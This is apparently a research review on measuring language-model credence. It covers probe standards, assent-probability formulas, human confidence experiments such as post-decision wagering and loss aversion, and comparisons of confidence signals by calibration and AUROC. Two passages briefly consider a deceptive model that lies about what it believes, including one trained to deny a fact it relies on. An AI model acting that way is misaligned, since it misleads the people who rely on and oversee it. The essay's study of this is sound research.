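| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | A marker for "true and easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | It obeys logic or the probability axioms and survives rewording | A marker for "true in the world of this novel" |
| Uniformity | Researchers can decode it in the same way in every subject area | A marker for long sentences |
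| Use | The model relies on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, to produce its output | For reliance alone, a marker for plural nouns |

The case for accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. If a representation is often wrong and its errors make no difference to performance, calling it a belief explains nothing. But accuracy on a test set is weak evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probe was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had trained on other negated sentences. The probe had learned something that accompanied truth in the original sentences but not in general.

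Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A representation should also work for combinations of sentences, so if a method can read the model's beliefs about Paris and about Proust, it can also read the model's belief in a sentence about both. But many coherent sets of sentences are not anyone's beliefs, such as the set of all sentences that are true in a consistent work of fiction. A method by Burns and colleagues that relied mainly on coherence was also unreliable when sentences contained negations.

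Uniformity matters mostly for practical reasons. If the same direction in the activations marks truth for cities and for numbers, researchers can read the model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found different directions even for positive and negated statements about cities. A model could also track truth piecemeal, with no single representation of belief, and an interpretationist would have no reason to object.

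The standard closest to the mentalist idea of a credence is that the model uses the representation. To test this, researchers change the representation and see whether behavior changes as a change of belief would explain. For example, they might push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. Such tests are harder when the model's goals are unclear, because the same change of belief would make an honest model and a deceptive one write different things, even though both do better with true beliefs.

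By these standards, the probe readout of 0.45 in the Limpopo example has a weak claim to be the model's credence. The probe was trained to predict correctness, which is some reason to expect it to be accurate, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Stated confidence and sampled-answer frequency are outputs rather than internal representations, so they could at most be evidence of a representation that meets the standards.

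### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber and colleagues define credence using only next-token probabilities, without a probe. They first ask whether a language model can have beliefs at all. A false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false is not a mistake. In a model trained only to predict text, internal states need only help with prediction, even if what they represent is false, so on this account the model has no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, and then they may be beliefs.

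For these models, the argument has four steps:

1. A credence attaches to a proposition, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. A definition of credence has to connect them.
2. The question "Is it the case that p?" makes the connection. The more strongly a model believes p, the more probable the answer "yes" should be, other things being equal.
3. A model can also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". The assent probability as(p) is therefore the sum over all such replies, and the dissent probability ds(p) is the sum over "no", "never" and the like.
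4. Some replies, such as a refusal to discuss the subject, express neither. They take up probability without indicating belief or disbelief, so the definition leaves them out and compares assent only with dissent.

The result, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection, is:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Is it the case that the Limpopo reaches the sea in Mozambique?" The probabilities of its replies, again invented, are as follows.

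| Reply | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | Assent |
| "Indeed" and other plain assents | 0.10 | Assent |
| "No" | 0.18 | Dissent |
| "Never" and other plain dissents | 0.02 | Dissent |
| "I am quite sure that it does" | 0.12 | Neither |
| Refusals and irrelevant replies | 0.08 | Neither |

Assent adds up to 0.60 and dissent to 0.20, so the credence is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. A shortcut that uses only "yes" and "no" gives 0.50/0.68, or about 0.74. Both are lower than the original token-probability confidence of 0.92, which applied to the word "Mozambique". P(True) is the closest of the usual signals, since it also measures agreement with a given claim.

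"I am quite sure that it does" expresses agreement, and counting it would raise the credence to 0.72/0.92, or 0.78. Hofweber and colleagues exclude it so that they can ask whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence. A model should write "I am certain" only if its credence is high. If the phrase itself helped to determine the credence, a model that overused it would raise its own credence and partly hide the mismatch between the two.

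The definition covers only what they call revealed belief, which shows in a model's answers to questions. It fails for a model that can lie, that is, assert something contrary to what it believes. If training had taught a model to deny a fact that it otherwise relied on, the formula would return a low credence in that fact. To identify the denial as a lie, researchers would need a way to establish what the model believes without relying on the text it produces. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that there is one, while Herrmann and Levinstein hope that researchers could use the model's internal representations.

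The two accounts also treat incoherence differently. Suppose the same model gets a credence of 0.75 for the positive statement and 0.40 for "The Limpopo does not reach the sea in Mozambique", which add up to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues would accept both numbers as the model's credences and call the model irrational, because they treat coherence as a norm for believers and not as part of what credence is. For Herrmann and Levinstein, a large enough mismatch would count against the idea that the numbers measure a belief at all.

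### From tokens to propositions

Keeling and Street are more skeptical about any formula of this kind, partly because of what they take a credence to be. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally. When these researchers say "the model is 75% confident", they mean confident in a claim about the world, such as who directed a film, rather than a claim about which token comes next. Many developers of these methods also want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and a useful, calibrated number would not achieve that if it reflected no belief.

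Keeling and Street also understand these claims in the mentalist sense. Researchers support the claims with reported confidence and repeated answers, and they expect the results to give insight into how the model works. If they meant credences in the behaviorist sense, they would cite evidence of consistent choices instead. The credences are supposed to play the same role in a language model as they do in people, even though the model runs on computer hardware rather than a brain.

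Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They set aside what models report about themselves, because training makes models imitate human language. Credences might explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated space by text commands and then describing it, but learned patterns in language might explain them too. Probes can detect information in a model's activations about whether sentences are true, but this does not show that the model has beliefs. A probe could predict truth equally well from desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions.

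Smolin and Wilder's decision experiments, two years later, added to the evidence for credences, since a single number fits many different choices made by the strongest models. A mentalist would still want to know whether a state inside the model causes those choices.

Keeling and Street argue that even if language models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them. A model with a credence of 0.75 might state 70% on one run and 80% on the next, so a single report matches the credence only by luck. Repeated sampling reduces this problem, but its results depend on settings such as temperature. More fundamentally, nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the share of sampled answers giving a particular response reflect a credence.

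Keeling and Street's objection to token probabilities applies directly to the Minimal Assent Connection. They consider the same ratio under the name "normalised bridge principle" and reject it. The ratio leaves out irrelevant words such as "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude to the proposition. If these words are included, and "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, then the model's uncertainty shows up both in the probabilities and in the meaning of the words, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence.

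Hofweber and colleagues' reason for leaving out hedged replies doesn't show that the remaining replies measure belief. Suppose a model answers "I'm not sure" with a probability of 0.97, "yes" with 0.02 and "no" with 0.01. The formula gives it a credence of 0.67. Swapping the last two probabilities gives 0.33. In both cases the result depends on 3% of the model's replies and ignores the one it almost always gives. The formula is more convincing when most of the probability goes to plain assent or dissent.

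The probability a model gives "yes" can also depend on how the question is worded. It can differ between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though both ask about the same proposition. Keeling and Street see no principled reason to prefer one wording. Hofweber and colleagues can choose "Is it the case that p?" as part of their definition. But if a credence exists before anyone asks about it, researchers need evidence that this question measures it better than the alternatives.

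## What happened when human confidence measures came apart

Psychologists have long faced the problem that Keeling and Street raise for language models. They can't observe a person's degree of belief, so they infer it from what the person says or does, and different methods give different answers.

The simplest measure is a rating. For instance, a person judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, then rates their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 3 (certain). In a post-decision wager, the person instead bets a small or large amount on the judgment, winning that amount if the judgment was right and losing it if the judgment was wrong. *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, 2010) treats ratings and wagers as rival ways to study how people's awareness relates to their performance.

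Researchers can measure confidence in animals, which can't give ratings, by letting them bet, opt out or wait. Kiani and Shadlen (2009) trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and sometimes offered them a smaller but certain reward for declining to answer. The monkeys declined more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned down the certain reward, they were more accurate than on trials that didn't offer it. Kepecs and colleagues (2008) made rats wait for a reward after classifying a mixture of two odors. The rats could give up and start a new trial, and they did so more often after choices that were likely to be wrong. Response time is a fifth measure, since people usually answer faster when they are more confident.

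*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) gives two reasons for preferring wagers to ratings. People may not bother to report their confidence precisely, but money gives them a reason to. They may also understand "confident" or "8 out of 10" in different ways, whereas with a wager they only need to understand the bet. Answers can also depend on how hard the questioner presses. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who withdrew her hand whenever she saw him, because he had once pricked it with a hidden pin. She denied remembering this, but after persistent questioning she said someone might have a pin in his hand.

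### Bets by a man with blindsight

In 2007 Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed wagers as an objective measure of awareness. One of their subjects, G.Y., had blindsight. After brain damage from a car accident, he could locate lights and detect patterns that he denied seeing. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he correctly judged whether a faint grating was present on 70% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. He bet high when he consciously saw the stimulus, but after only 48% of his correct judgments about the faint grating.

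The low bets cost him money. If p is the probability of being right, the expected gain from a stake s is:

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s

The larger stake gains more on average whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%, so anyone who expects to do better than chance should choose it. At 70% correct, a stake of 2 gains an average of 0.8 per trial, while a stake of 1 gains 0.4. The three researchers concluded that G.Y. was not aware that his judgments were correct.

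People without brain damage showed a similar pattern. Participants memorized strings of letters, learned afterwards that the strings followed a rule, and judged whether new strings followed it too. They were right 81% of the time but bet high after only 45% of their correct answers.

In a third experiment, people drew cards from four decks, two of which made money overall. They soon favored the good decks, but usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before betting heavily. The delay disappeared when the researchers asked players every ten trials what they knew about the game, apparently because the questions made players more aware of what they knew. Persaud thinks this explains why two earlier teams, which had questioned players in different ways, disagreed about whether players knew which decks were good.

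People's bets don't always match their better-informed behavior. Ted Ruffman and colleagues asked three-year-olds to predict where a character in a story would go and to bet counters on it. The children tended to bet high on wrong predictions, while looking toward the right place.

### Bets also reflect a dislike of losing

The argument about G.Y. assumes that he gave gains and losses equal weight. Most people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it, which psychologists call loss aversion. If a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, and p is the probability of being right, the larger stake is worth choosing only when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > λ/(1 + λ). For a λ of 2.5 the threshold is 0.71, so someone who knew he was right 70% of the time would still bet low.

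Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested whether stakes change bets when perception stays the same. Thirteen people saw a string of four letters flash briefly, decided whether it was a word and bet on their decision. The low bet was always 50 pence, but the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. To afford the larger stakes, the researchers counted only one randomly chosen trial per block towards the winnings.

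The size of the stake did not affect how well people told words from non-words, but the larger the high bet, the less often people chose it after a correct answer. Fleming and Dolan reproduced this with a model in which the pain of losing grows faster with the stake than the pleasure of winning, so that larger bets require more confidence. The model fitted much better with a separate weight for losses, which averaged 2.74 and ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across individuals.

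We therefore can't tell from G.Y.'s 48% what he was aware of, because a different stake could have raised or lowered it. Comparisons between patients and healthy people are also unreliable unless researchers know how much each group dislikes losing.

Colin Clifford and colleagues had already raised another objection by showing that a model could reproduce G.Y.'s behavior even if it used the same sensory evidence for the judgment and the bet. Persaud replied that G.Y. would then have used this evidence well for the judgment but not for the bet, which is hard to explain if he was aware of it. Loss aversion is one possible explanation, since only the bet involves choosing how much to risk.

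Opting out has the same weakness. Fleming and Dolan cite an experiment in which people could leave questions on an aptitude test blank. Raising the penalty for wrong answers lowered their scores, because they required more confidence before answering.

### Bias and sensitivity

Higher stakes mostly changed how much confidence people needed before they bet high. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) uses the term metacognitive bias for a general tendency towards high or low confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. For language models, AUROC measures sensitivity, and a gap between average confidence and accuracy indicates bias.

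In the letter-string experiment, one percentage can mix up people's awareness with their willingness to bet high. People bet high after 45% of their right answers, which suggests little awareness, but they bet high after only 32% of their wrong answers. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer has the higher bet about 31% of the time (0.45 × 0.68), and the bets are the same about 52% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57, so the bets carried some information about which answers were right, though people were reluctant to bet high.

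Stakes can also affect sensitivity. For the least visible letter strings in Fleming and Dolan's experiment, a measure of how well bets separated right from wrong answers fell from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets. Their model had not predicted this drop, and they had no firm explanation for it.

Bias can also change when accuracy does not. In *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction* (Rahnev, 2021), 26 people viewed tilted striped patches and decided which of two overlapping groups each came from, one leaning clockwise on average and the other counterclockwise. In one condition, the groups' average tilts were 2.4° to either side of vertical, with a standard deviation of 6°. In the other, both figures were three times as large, which made the task equally hard.

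People did equally well in both conditions, and their average response times differed by only 7 milliseconds. But on a four-point scale their confidence averaged 2.43 in the first condition and 2.81 in the second, and 25 of the 26 people were more confident in the second.

The likely reason is that people didn't fully adjust their standards between conditions. The tilt needed for a given rating should have been three times as large in the second condition, but it was only about twice as large. In Rahnev's model, cutoffs that should be at 10° and 30° shift to 12.4° and 24.1°. Participants knew the whole design, did the two conditions in separate blocks and received feedback after every trial, so ignorance can't explain the effect. The patches were also easy to see in both conditions, so Rahnev attributes it to the step that turns a perception into a rating.

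Sensitivity depends on the difficulty of the task. Someone who guesses every time can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend comparing sensitivity with performance. The usual measure of performance is d′ ("d-prime"), which for a task with signal and noise trials is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signal trials the person identifies as signal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise trials the person mistakes for signal. The function z converts each rate to a position on the standard normal curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ of an ideal observer whose confidence ratings would separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's do. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. When judging confidence, a person with an efficiency of 0.7 loses 30% of the evidence available for the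 decision.

No score for how well confidence ratings track accuracy has turned out to be ideal. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 such scores on six large datasets. One test lowered confidence by a point on a few correct trials and raised it by a point on a few wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as valid scores should. In one dataset, average meta-d′, one of the 17, fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as the share of altered trials rose to 2%, 4% and 6%.

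The scores depended only weakly on bias, but many depended strongly on task performance. Most also had poor test-retest reliability, so a person who scored well in one session might not in another. Rahnev concluded that no measure is perfect and that the best choice depends on the purpose. These measures only score ratings people have already given, so they can't show whether ratings are better than bets.

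### Bets compared with words

Dienes and Seth made that comparison with the letter-string task in *Gambling on the unconscious* (2009). Forty students bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 30 others said whether they were guessing or at least somewhat sure. A further 30 made a no-loss bet. They picked one of two face-down cards, one of which won a sweet, and then chose whether the prize would depend on that card or on their answer. Nobody could lose a sweet, so loss aversion could not affect the choice.

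| Measure | Share of low-confidence responses | Accuracy at high confidence minus accuracy at low confidence | Related to risk aversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet of one or two sweets | 63% | 10.5 points | Yes |
| "Guess" or "sure" | 46% | 15.2 points | Not detectably |
| No-loss bet | 28% | 17 points | Not detectably |

Ordinary bets were no better than confidence stated in words at separating right from wrong answers. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for their advantage was 2 points. Betting also made risk-averse students seem less aware of what they knew. Dienes and Seth measured risk aversion by asking students how much they would pay for lottery tickets.

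In the no-loss group, students who preferred the card were still right about 58% of the strings. They knew something about the rule but apparently didn't realize it. But the low share of card choices may overstate confidence, because some students who relied on their answer may have had no preference between it and the card.

Bets did better than reports in a study that measured people's confidence before they answered. Nagamura and Onishi (2025), in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, played two sequences of seven tones to 204 people, who had to say whether the sequences matched. Before hearing the second sequence, 100 of them reported whether they remembered the first, and the other 104 chose a bet. The safe bet earned one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The risky bet earned two points for a right answer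 and lost one for a wrong one, so it had the higher expected score when the chance of being right was above 50%. The two groups matched the sequences equally well, but metacognitive efficiency was higher in the betting group.

After answering, both groups rated their confidence on the same five-point scale, and the betting group was more efficient here too. The instruction to bet may therefore have changed how people monitored their memory, not just how they reported it, so the result doesn't show that bets are a better measure of the same underlying confidence. The groups also received different feedback, since one learned whether each answer was right and the other learned how many points it had earned. Nagamura and Onishi suggest that betting avoids an error-prone verbal step, or that the prospect of losing points helps, but they could not test either idea with this experiment.

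Betting on an answer and stating confidence in it may even depend on different mental processes. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) had 160 students choose between two patches that differed in shade or dot density. Half of the students then answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?", and the other half chose a triangle or a circle. Both groups had the same payoffs. Students won or lost 30 pence if they answered "yes" or chose the triangle, and 10 pence if they answered "no" or chose the circle.

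Half of each group had to identify speakers' states of mind from recorded phrases at the same time. This task lowered meta-d′ from 1.76 to 1.13 for the yes-or-no question, but only from 1.38 to 1.33 for the shapes. The evidence that the effects differed was moderate (p = 0.03). In another experiment, 50 children and teenagers did both versions, and their efficiency on one did not correlate with their efficiency on the other.

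Nicholson and colleagues suggest that people can bet well without judging their own state of mind. An easy decision goes smoothly, which feels good, and people who feel good take more risks. A monkey could bet successfully in the same way without representing its own uncertainty.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Theories of confidence differ on what confidence is computed from. In a first-order model, the choice and the confidence come from the same evidence. Suppose the brain registers the motion of the dots as a noisy number x, which is usually positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. The person answers "right" if x is above zero and is more confident the further x is from zero. Kepecs and colleagues similarly modeled the rats' confidence as the distance between an odor mixture and the category boundary. Kiani and Shadlen found that the activity of neurons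 involved in the monkeys' decision also predicted whether the monkeys would opt out.

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, asked 11 people to sort tilted images into categories and rate their confidence, with six levels of image quality. A model that used only the perceived tilt fitted the ratings poorly, so distance from the category boundary was not enough to explain them, and people must also have considered how reliable their perception was. But simple rules that combined tilt and reliability fitted better than a model in which people computed the probability of being right. Human ratings, too, may therefore be something other than reports of a probability, although Adler and Ma deliberately did not tell participants what probability each rating stood for.

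First-order models also can't explain how people sometimes know at once that they have pressed the wrong key. If a person always chooses the more probable of two options, confidence based on the same evidence can't fall below 50%, the level of a pure guess.

Fleming and Daw (2017) developed a second-order model in which people can detect such errors. A person makes a choice using one sample of evidence and evaluates it using another, which is related to the first but not identical. They can't access the first sample directly during the evaluation, so they also use the choice as a clue to the correct answer. Suppose someone has answered "right" in a task where 80% of answers are correct. The choice alone favors "right" by 4 to 1. If the second sample favors "left" by 10 to 1 and its errors are independent of the first sample's, the combined odds of "right" to "left" are 4 to 10. Confidence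 in the answer is then 4/14, or 0.29, so the person can tell that it was probably a mistake.

If the two samples are identical, the second can't reveal an error that the first didn't. Fleming and Lau describe an earlier model of memory that has the same structure, and in it confidence follows accuracy more closely when the samples are more strongly correlated. People can also notice an error because new evidence arrives after they choose, but then their confidence depends on that evidence as well as the evidence that produced the choice.

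Token-probability confidence has the same lower limit as first-order confidence. When a language model uses greedy decoding to choose between two options, the chosen option must have at least half of their combined probability. P(True), measured after the model answers, can be below 0.5. A value below 0.5 would be consistent with second-order confidence but wouldn't prove it, because measuring P(True) also changes the prompt.

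### Using these methods on language models

Researchers who studied people made progress by working out what else affects each measure of confidence, rather than by settling on one measure. Fleming and Dolan's model separates perceptual evidence from attitudes to loss, and Rahnev's separates the evidence from the cutoffs for each rating. Dienes and Seth redesigned the bet to remove losses, but still recommend verbal ratings where they are convenient. They argue that no measure can be trusted in advance and that each must be tested by checking whether it behaves as theory predicts.

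Researchers could study a language model's signals in the same way. They could predict how stated confidence should change with the evidence, the wording of the answer and the prompt, then vary each factor separately. Kim and Kang did part of this when they kept an answer fixed and changed the text before it.

Some of these comparisons are easier with a language model, because researchers can rerun it from the same starting point. In the card game, questions about the decks changed what players knew, and Dienes and Seth used different students for each measure. A researcher can instead copy a conversation with a model, then ask for a rating in one copy and offer a bet in the other, so that neither request affects the other. Repeated sampling also requires a fresh start each time, whereas a person who heard the same question 100 times would remember the earlier answers.

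Agreement between confidence measures is weaker evidence of a shared internal estimate in a language model than in a person. Rats and monkeys show doubt without words, so confidence doesn't have to come from learning how people talk about it. A language model, however, learns from text in which people express confidence, place bets and try to avoid losses. If its stated confidence and its bets agree, both may reflect the same internal estimate, or the model may have learned both patterns from human writing.

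Two of the psychologists' other tools don't transfer well to language models. The first is response time. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so it has no close equivalent, and the nearest substitute is the number of reasoning tokens it generates. The second is precise control over the evidence in a perceptual task. Rahnev could calculate that even a perfect observer of the tilted patches would reach a d′ of only 0.8, but nobody can make a similar calculation for a question about where the Limpopo reaches the sea.

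## Accuracy as a reason to prefer one signal

Researchers who have to choose between confidence signals usually ask which one best predicts whether the model's answers are right. It is tempting to go further and treat the winner as the model's own degree of belief. Written out, the argument is:

1. Credences aim at truth. A credence in a true proposition is better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false one is better the closer it is to 0.
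2. One signal tracks truth better than the others.
3. Therefore, that signal is the model's credence.

Credences plausibly aim at truth, but they can be inaccurate, as with the doctor who was 90% sure of diagnoses that were right only 60% of the time. The conclusion follows only if the most accurate signal must also be the one that aims at truth.

The length of a model's answer shows how this can fail. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured a dozen signals in eight open models. On one set of competition math problems, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965, probably because hard problems take more steps. Yet hardly anyone would call an answer's length the model's degree of belief in it. Length can also make a measure of doubt look more accurate than it is. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for one model,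 but only 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

The claim that one signal tracks truth best has its own difficulty, because the winner depends on how researchers measure accuracy.

### Why calibration can't choose

Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that always reported the base rate, the overall share of right answers. That alone made it perfectly calibrated, but it didn't help find the wrong answers.

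A real model came close to this. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 100 photos of food and on versions spoiled by blur, glare, low light and other faults. The two-billion-parameter model chose the right dish from four options about 90% of the time and stated a confidence of about 0.9 almost regardless of the photo. Its stated confidence had a better ECE than its token-probability confidence (0.011 versus 0.053) but a much worse AUROC (0.56 versus 0.95).

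Researchers can also add calibration afterwards. In temperature scaling, they recompute the confidence with a different softmax temperature τ, which they choose using separate questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues found that this simple method was often the most effective of those they tried. For two options whose logits differ by d, the confidence in the favored option is:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ))

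Suppose a model assigns 0.92 to its answer on many two-option questions but is right on only 64% of them. A probability of 0.92 means d is 2.44. With a fitted τ of 4.1, d/τ is 0.60 and the confidence falls to about 0.64, which matches the model's accuracy. The same τ turns 0.99 into 0.75 and 0.80 into 0.58. The three confidences stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The model's answers don't change either, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

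With more than two options, temperature scaling keeps the options for each question in the same order but can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The model is slightly more confident on the first, but at a temperature of 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, and the order reverses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* treats AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling, which is strictly true only for two options.

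Rescaling can calibrate almost any signal that carries information, and even a useless signal becomes calibrated if every score is replaced with the base rate. Some methods get an ECE close to zero by giving every answer nearly the same score, so *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) doesn't highlight the best ECE scores in its main comparisons. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a signal is the model's credence, and poor calibration doesn't rule it out, because overconfident people have credences too.

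A fitted correction may also fail on new material. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clear photos, where it cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photos, the model was right 22% of the time, but its stated confidence was still 0.87. The same correction raised that confidence further and increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Althoubi combined six signals into one score, fitted it on one family of models and applied it to another. The ranking mostly carried over, but a score fitted on Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on the Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo 3.

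### What discrimination measures

Discrimination is a harder test, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the answers can improve it. But a high AUROC may show only that a signal separates easy questions from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.799 for a token score when researchers pooled many solutions to many questions. When they compared right and wrong solutions to the same question, it was only 0.583. About 99% of the pairs in the pooled figure came from different questions, so the score's weak performance within questions hardly affected that figure.

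On multiple-choice tests, luck also limits the AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance g of being right each time. Its accuracy a is then K + (1 − K)g. No signal from inside the model can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so Althoubi derives this upper limit:

maximum AUROC = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)g/a

K/a is the share of correct answers that the model knew, and the rest of the formula gives half credit for lucky guesses. One Gemma 3 model answered 38.6% of questions correctly on a hard science test with four options per question, which makes K about 0.18 and the limit 0.735. The agreement among its samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which is low compared with 1 but less so compared with the limit.

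Which signal ranks answers better can also depend on how ranking is measured. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among samples had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence did better on a measure of how the error rate changed as the model answered more of the questions. With so few questions, neither difference was reliable.

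Which signal scores best can depend on how the score is calculated. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) scored each signal using a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are discarded. Sampled agreement ranked first when the researchers joined the points on the curve with straight lines, and fourth when they used steps.

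### Which signal has ranked answers best

Early comparisons gave conflicting results. Kim and Kang recount that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that agreement among answers usually beat stated confidence, and that a mixture of the two did best in 13 of 20 cases. Those models are long out of date, and Kim and Kang's own experiments showed that changing the prompt can reverse such a comparison.

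In more recent tests of models that answer without reasoning first, token probabilities have often ranked answers better than stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* gives AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token-probability confidence in four such models, and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), numerical stated confidence did about as badly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68. The models put 87–97% of their ratings at the top of the scale, so the ratings did little to distinguish one answer from another.

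The gap was largest in the vision-language models, and it grew with model size. Ferdous compared models with two and seven billion parameters, both stored at reduced precision. From the smaller size to the larger, the AUROC of token probabilities rose from 0.80 to 0.98, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. The models got most photos right, so these averages rest on few errors. But on the darkest photos in the companion study, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62, no better than the 0.68 of stated confidence.

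Token probabilities lose this advantage in reasoning models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compared the two signals in seven combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four. One likely reason is that reasoning often resolves the model's uncertainty before it writes the answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cut off a Gemini model's reasoning after 90% of its length and asked for an answer there to get a more graded reading of confidence.

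Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning more directly with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters. In the smaller model's combined score, the fitted weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. So when the model reasoned, a more confident answer token counted as evidence against the answer, given the other five signals. The larger model had a negative weight in both modes, so the reversal isn't general.

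The reasoning may provide a better token signal. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that, on math problems, patterns across all the reasoning tokens were more reliable than single token probabilities. But Mallappa's earlier result is a reason for caution, because one popular score of this kind mostly measured the length of the solution.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among samples for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they used several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the AUROCs.

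| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science, health and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Stated confidence beat agreement on average, but with eight samples, agreement did better on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and on a small set of competition math problems (0.900 against 0.817).

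The last column shows that a simple average of the two signals from two samples was more accurate than either signal alone from eight. This is awkward for the argument from accuracy, because if the most accurate number is the model's credence, then the credence is an average that Del and colleagues calculated outside the model from two separate runs. It is more natural to say that the two signals carry different information about the answer, and that someone who wants to predict errors should use both.

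Newer commercial models can also give informative ratings of their own work. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence after working through tasks as agents. The AUROCs of these ratings ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 on one set of tasks, but from 0.58 to 0.83 on another. Which signal ranks highest therefore depends on the model and the task.

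### Errors that a probe detects and the output doesn't show

Probes seem to offer the strongest case that an accurate signal is hidden inside the model. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some versions, they altered the result of an earlier step so that it was, for example, off by one or ten times too large. They then trained a linear probe to tell the altered problems from the originals.

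The probe had an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, while the best score computed from the output probabilities reached between 0.57 and 0.69. The four models that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the models gave almost only the extreme values, and answers rated high were wrong about as often as answers rated low. The probe also detected kinds of error that were missing from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.91, so it had not just memorized particular kinds of mistake.

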